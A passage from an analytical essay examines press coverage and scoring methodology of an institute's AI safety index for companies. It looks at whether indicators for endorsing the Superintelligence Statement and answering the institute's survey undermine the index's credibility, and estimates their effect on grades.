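A rater that finds every company inadequate may look like a campaigner, and readers may stop listening. None of the five July stories dismissed the index. Axios came closest to treating the institute as a campaigner when it pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that prominent panellists share its concerns. But this came late in the article, after Axios had reported the findings as news, and Axios didn't suggest that the low grades were wrong.

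Axios cited who runs the index and who sits on the panel as reasons for caution, not the low grades. Those facts would have been the same if the institute had given Anthropic an A and everyone else a B, and critics from the other side might then have accused it of being too close to the industry. A more generous scale would therefore do little to answer the charge of advocacy.

The institute also makes itself easier to criticize because a company can lose credit for declining to join its campaign. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which opposes work that could lead to superintelligence. According to Kulp, the institute itself had enlisted public figures, from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, to sign the statement. A second indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey.

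These two indicators probably make little difference to most of the grades. If panellists gave equal weight to all ten indicators for Information Sharing, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, and the most that both could add would be

2 × 4.3 ÷ 60 = 0.14 points.

That is too little to change the order of the top four companies, but much more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai, which answered the survey, beat Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Panellists choose their own weights, so the real effect may be smaller or larger.

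The endorsement indicator damages the index's credibility more than its weight suggests, because a company that wants to discredit its F can point to that indicator without discussing its missing safety framework. The institute could move the endorsement from the score to a separate list of companies' public positions. The score would lose very little information about how carefully any company manages its risks.
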